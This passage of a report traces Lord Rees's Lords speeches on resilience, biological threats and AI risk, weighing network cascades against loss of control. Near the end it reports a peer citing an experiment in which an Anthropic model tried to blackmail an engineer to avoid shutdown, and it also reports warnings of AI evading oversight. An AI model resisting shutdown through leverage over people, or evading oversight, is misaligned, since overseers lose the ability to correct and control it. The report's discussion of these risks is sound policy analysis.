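| A yearly debate in Parliament on the risk assessment | Accepted | Partly adopted, as an annual statement |
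| Risk assessment over five years, and 15 for some risks | Up to five years, but not for most malicious risks | Partly adopted |
| An independent resilience office under a Chief Risk Officer | Promised to consider it | Partly adopted: a head of resilience, but no independent office |
| A public brochure on emergencies every two years | Agreed in principle | Partly adopted: a "Be Ready" campaign, but no booklet for every household |
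| Legal status for Local Resilience Forums | Agreed in principle | Not adopted; the 2026 committee asked again |
| A legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans | Refused | Not adopted; the 2026 committee wanted statutory duties for essential businesses |
| Pay for volunteers who miss work in an emergency | Refused | Not among the 2026 committee's main recommendations |

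Ministers published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025, and in a progress report the UK Government (2026) described the country's risks as more complex and interconnected than ever. The 2026 committee counted dozens of resilience committees, strategies and frameworks, but found that most were not connected and that leadership was missing. It recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, much as Rees had in 2023. The independent institute he had proposed did not exist either. In a July 2026 speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer asked for an arm's-length body like the Climate Change Committee to mark "the Government's homework".

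### Biological risk

The committee's clearest success was the new Biological Security Strategy. The committee had called the failure to carry out the 2018 version a significant gap in the country's defences. In *Biosecurity and Infectious Diseases*, Rees (2024) welcomed the new strategy and improvements to the risk register on 18 January 2024. He asked the minister what had happened to the "100-day mission", a plan launched at the G7 in 2021 to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat.

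Rees argued that modern societies cope worse with disease than medieval ones did. European villages went on functioning when the Black Death killed half their people, but a country today could face serious unrest as soon as its hospitals were full, perhaps before 1 per cent had died. A pandemic might therefore do enormous social damage while killing far too few people to threaten human survival.

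His first concern was accidents. He said nobody could rule out a leak from the Wuhan laboratory as the origin of Covid-19, and recalled that a leak at Pirbright in Surrey had caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. He wanted better security and independent monitoring at the world's level 4 laboratories, which have the strictest containment. He thought it even more important that scientists not experiment on lethal pathogens in less secure laboratories.

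Deliberate release worried him more. He thought governments, and terrorists with specific aims, would never release an engineered disease because they could not control its spread. His "real nightmare" was a lone individual with the right skills who did not care who caught it. Rees was probably too confident about governments. The Soviet Union secretly developed contagious diseases as weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them, although this does not show that it would have used them.

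Nuclear weapons require elaborate, conspicuous equipment that international inspectors can monitor. Biotechnology is small in scale, and thousands of university and company laboratories use the same tools for legitimate work. Rees doubted that governments could enforce biotechnology rules worldwide any better than they enforce drug or tax laws. Those laws are still useful when many people break them, whereas a single breach of a rule on pathogens might start a pandemic.

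Rees worried about the spread of expertise because, even if malicious people remain extremely rare, there will be more of them with dangerous skills as more people acquire those skills. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 10,000 people could make a dangerous pathogen and that one in 100,000 of them would try to release it in any year. That implies one attempt a decade on average. If easier technology gave 100,000 people the same ability, there would be one attempt a year, and controls that stopped nine in ten attempts would only bring the rate back to one a decade.

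His proposals for laboratories would do more to prevent accidents than to stop such a person, who could work where no inspector visits. Finding that person in advance would probably require much closer surveillance of scientists and their purchases. In 2018 Rees predicted that society would accept more intrusion and less privacy. In 2024 he again described the conflict between freedom, privacy and security. He called for clear thinking and well-made policy but offered no other way to settle the conflict, and he hoped that vaccines and antidotes would keep up with the threat.

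## What has he told the Lords about AI, and has his view changed?

Rees set out his views on AI in speeches on 19 November 2018, 24 July 2023 and 4 June 2026. His views changed little, although the technology changed greatly. The main addition came in 2023, when he began telling peers that he feared the failure of linked networks more than a takeover by superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

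### The 2018 speech

The first speech was in a debate on a report by the Lords select committee on AI. Rees (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, called machine learning, in which computers learn from examples instead of detailed instructions, "potentially stupendous". He thought it might find better drugs, and noted that it could already manage traffic and power grids.

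His first worry was about decisions that affect individuals. When an AI system has a bug, its makers cannot always find it. Rees said that people facing prison, surgery or a poor credit rating would expect to know the reasons and be able to dispute them. He thought they could reasonably feel uneasy about leaving such decisions to an algorithm, even if machines decided better on average. If human lenders wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants and an algorithm wrongly refuses 50, the algorithm is better overall. But if it gives no reasons, those 50 people have nothing specific to challenge, and nobody may notice if most of them live in the same town.

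He also thought power was passing from governments to companies, because a "multinational quasi-monopoly" would hold records of everyone's movements, health and spending. He drew on *The Malicious Use of AI* when discussing misuse. Colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford had contributed to the report, which was published that February. AI would make existing kinds of cyberattack easier, so more people could carry them out. It could also help attackers to co-ordinate drones, interfere with driverless cars and aim misinformation at the people most likely to believe it.

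Rees expected machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail, along with routine legal work, accountancy, computer coding, medical diagnosis and even some surgery. He wanted governments to redistribute the resulting wealth by employing many more carers for the old, the young and the sick, with better pay and status. He preferred this to a universal income because he thought people should do useful work, if they could, rather than receive a handout. Some of the carers would help people who struggled with online services, such as a disabled person living alone and claiming benefits through a website. He asked the minister whether the "earnings of robots" could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare.

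### Which of his expectations AI overtook

Rees left open whether machines would ever outthink people. He said that staff at the AI company DeepMind, whose Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had reached its goal years early, were confident about the prospect, but that the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such hopes would remain science fiction for a long time.

His own doubts were about how machines learn. A computer can play millions of games and find out at once whether it has won. To learn about human behaviour, he argued, it would have to observe real people in homes and workplaces, where things happen too slowly. People would see machines as intelligent beings only once this barrier was overcome, he said, and "perhaps it never will" be. Machines' much faster thinking could then give them advantages over us.

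Developers got round much of this barrier by training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text that people had already written. A computer can process text far faster than it could observe daily life in people's homes. In the July 2023 debate, Lord Skidelsky described a philosophy lecturer who had put an essay question to ChatGPT. A colleague found the answer "uncannily human" and gave it a lower second-class mark (2:2) (Hansard, 2023).

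In 2018 Rees hoped that society would never accept machines in place of teaching assistants who read to children with real empathy. In a debate on 5 June 2026, Lord Knight cited a survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16, of whom 26 per cent preferred the attention of an AI companion to human connection (Hansard, 2026). People may accept a machine in place of a person whether or not it has any empathy.

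His predictions about work and misuse held up better. He had foreseen convincing fake videos, and machines that could write emails in someone else's name. By 2026 Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, the former Lord Chief Justice, was telling peers that heavy investment in AI was changing how lawyers work and train.

### How he ranked the dangers in 2023

In July 2023 Rees put his worry about superior machines second, even though machines had by then overcome much of the barrier he described in 2018.

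Rees told the House that headlines about human extinction "may be scaremongering", but he thought the misuse or malfunction of AI could threaten society on the scale of a pandemic. He was less concerned about an AI takeover than about people coming to depend on interconnected networks. Their failure could disrupt the electricity grid, GPS or the internet, and cause breakdowns that "cascade globally". He had described the same danger in his 2015 speech on blackouts, and now included AI among its causes.

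Rees proposed that developers test new algorithms thoroughly before wide deployment, as drug companies must test medicines. The comparison only partly helps with the danger he feared most, a cascade. A drug trial measures what one fixed substance does to patients, but many systems that each pass their own test might still cause a cascade through their effects on one another.

Rees also wanted an enforceable regulatory system with global reach, because a few multinational companies dominate the industry and could move between countries to escape regulation, as they do to escape fair taxation. If they can avoid tax, it would be difficult to use their profits to pay for carers, as he proposed again in the same speech.

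His ranking was still tentative. He ended by saying it was not yet clear whether robots would be "idiot savants" or show wide-ranging superhuman intelligence, or whether people should worry more about breakdowns or about "being outsmarted".

Viscount Camrose, the minister, told Rees that the government had met the big AI developers. On jobs, he cited a World Economic Forum report in which 50 per cent of organisations expected AI to lead to job growth and 25 per cent expected job losses. He did not address the redistribution of wealth or the comparison with drug testing. Lord Ravensdale, who had opened the debate, singled out Rees's call for enforceable global rules in his closing speech.

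Rees did not always raise AI after that. In the King's Speech debate that November, the month of the government's AI Safety Summit, he mentioned it only in a quotation from Blair and Hague. On 13 February 2024 he and his colleagues on the Science and Technology Committee questioned Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. In the transcript, *Government Chief Scientific Adviser (one-off session)* (2024), the questions about AI come from other members. McLean told them that it was right for now to leave regulation to the existing regulators, who each know their own field, but that the arrangement needed careful watching.

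Rees instead asked McLean about preparing for extreme risks, including who would be in charge in an emergency and whether a chief constable could force people to leave their homes below a dangerous dam. She said a recent exercise had exposed the same uncertainty, as most of the government's chief scientists did not know what local responders would have done before central government became involved. Such confusion could matter as much as the original fault in a cascading network failure.

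### The debate of June 2026

Rees gave his latest speech in a question for short debate in Grand Committee. Lord Holmes had asked the government what it thought of the case for an AI regulation bill. Some listings title the speech *AI Regulation Bill*, but no bill was before the House. Such debates last about an hour, and most speakers had roughly two minutes.

In *AI Regulation Bill*, Rees (2026) welcomed machines that supplement white-collar work and said this "clearly needs regulation at a national level". He asked peers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to advances that were both exhilarating and frightening. He thought that warnings of extinction from experts such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton "may be an exaggeration". He was again more concerned that networks would break down, and he now added that they might be sabotaged. He called this the biggest scare of the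 coming decades. In January 2024 he had called a lone individual releasing an engineered disease a "real nightmare", so his fear of network failure may have grown, although he did not compare the two.

He did not mention carers, contestable decisions or drug-style testing this time, but the speech was so short that the omission is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about them.

Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, because it has so many applications and each regulator understands its own sector (Hansard, 2026). In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. She did not respond to Rees by name.

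This approach suits the part of his speech about jobs and professional work, since a regulator of lawyers or doctors can judge how that profession uses AI. It does much less to address a failure that starts in one sector and spreads to others. Holmes asked the minister what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. She replied that consistency is not always the most important principle.

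### Where the law stood

The Labour government had made a stronger commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, to binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, complained in the June 2026 debate that ministers had dropped the policy. Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why, and Lloyd repeated the case for regulation at the point of use.

The 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill, but it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", trials that regulators supervise under adapted rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that successful trials might lead ministers to set aside some laws permanently. As of June 2026, Britain had no general AI statute and relied on laws such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law, which cover some uses of AI. Lord Tarassenko had proposed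 a private member's bill to make the AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced models, an independent statutory body, but it did not win a place in the ballot for such bills.

The legislation closest to Rees's main worry is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, described its origin to the Science and Technology Committee on 5 November 2024, at a hearing Rees attended (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). Kyle said a classified briefing on his first day in office had alarmed him so much that he asked for a bill within a couple of days. Rees left the committee in January 2025 and so lost a regular opportunity to question ministers about such plans.

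Nearly two years after Kyle's request, the bill was still in the Commons. Lloyd said it would make organisations manage cyber, physical and operational risks together, without naming particular technologies. That fits Rees's concern with both breakdown and sabotage. But the bill places duties on organisations in Britain, and he was worried about a failure that spreads across the world.

### Why he thinks control is harder than with nuclear weapons

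Rees had earlier argued that people can use biology to do great harm without the conspicuous facilities that let inspectors police nuclear weapons. In June 2026 he extended this argument to cyber criminals.

Lord Anderson had given peers a good example in 2023. Drug researchers use AI with public data on toxic substances to discard dangerous molecules. Someone who told a freely available model to look for such molecules instead could find previously unknown nerve agents with little more than a computer and an internet connection. They would still have to make the chemical, but an inspector who visited at the design stage would see an ordinary computer.

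The comparison works less well for the companies that develop the most powerful models, because they need huge numbers of advanced chips in very large data centres. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park made this point in a debate on 8 January 2026, in which Rees did not speak. According to Hansard (2026), Goldsmith noted that those chips can be made only with specialised machines, which are scarce, and that governments can use this to monitor the industry. He asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Rees had heard a similar argument about hardware in 2018, when he chaired the all-party group's meeting on AI.

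Governments could therefore inspect a leading AI company much as they inspect a nuclear site, if they agreed to. Rees's doubts are more convincing about models that developers have released for anyone to copy. In the debate of 5 June 2026, Lord Waldegrave gave the example of Evo 2, an open-source model trained on genetic sequences. He said some people believed that anyone who wanted to make a biological weapon could already evade its safeguards.

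### Peers who put loss of control first

Rees's position on extinction falls between those of two Conservative peers who spoke before him in July 2023. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, did not want "scaremongering about the future" to distract from present opportunities and risks. Lord Fairfax devoted his speech to the risk of human extinction and asked who would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

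Stowell's committee later published a report on large language models, which gave existential risk seven of its 259 paragraphs. The committee considered the risk possible but unlikely to materialise within three years. In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Lord Strasburger (2024), a Liberal Democrat who sat with Rees on the Science and Technology Committee, thought this far too relaxed. He was more worried about people losing control of AI than about anyone misusing it. He argued that humanity would get no second chance, and supported this by quoting Rees's insurance argument from a talk a decade earlier.

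That seriously challenges Rees's ranking. Suppose a worldwide network collapse would kill ten million people and has a 1 in 100 chance in any year. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. The extinction of eight billion people would have the same expected toll at a yearly chance of only 1 in 80,000. Counting the future generations whom Rees wants Parliament to protect would lower that threshold much further. His own insurance reasoning would put network failure first only if he thought extinction extremely improbable. "May be an exaggeration" is a much weaker claim, and he gave no probability for either danger in these speeches.

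He has a reasonable defence, since these probabilities are guesses and governments already know how to make networks sturdier. In January 2026 Baroness Bennett, the Green peer, showed how ordinary the danger is by describing a power cut in Berlin a few days earlier that had hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes. The power failed on a Saturday, she said, and many of them were not reconnected until the Wednesday. She doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and thought that relying on AI for tasks such as flood warning would leave people more exposed when power or data failed.

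Peers who feared loss of control had more evidence by 2026 than in 2023. In his question in January 2026, Fairfax quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Goldsmith cited an experiment in which a model from the AI company Anthropic tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that it faced shutdown. Fairfax wanted Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and push for an international ban, while Goldsmith wanted a ban until people knew how to control it. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said some experts expected AI to match human abilities generally by 2030. He pointed to the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control.

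Other evidence supported Rees's fear of sabotage. Clement-Jones said in the January debate that Anthropic had detected a large cyber-espionage campaign the previous September in which attackers used AI that could act on its own. A few months later, the company gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at cyberattacks. In June, Lloyd treated Mythos as a cyber security issue, while Watson saw it as a warning about what developers might build next. Watson also linked it to AI systems that improve themselves without human help.

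Both readings are plausible, which makes it hard to rank the two dangers separately. An AI system that escaped human control could do much of its damage through the power grids and communications that Rees worries about. Baroness Kidron, another crossbencher, argued in January that people would lose control because they had built systems in which "no one is responsible" and nobody could intervene in time. Backup power and manual controls would limit the harm from an accident or a criminal attack, and perhaps from a rogue system of modest ability. They would help much less against a superintelligence that could anticipate the repairs, so anyone who thinks one is possible has reason to want rules on its development as well.
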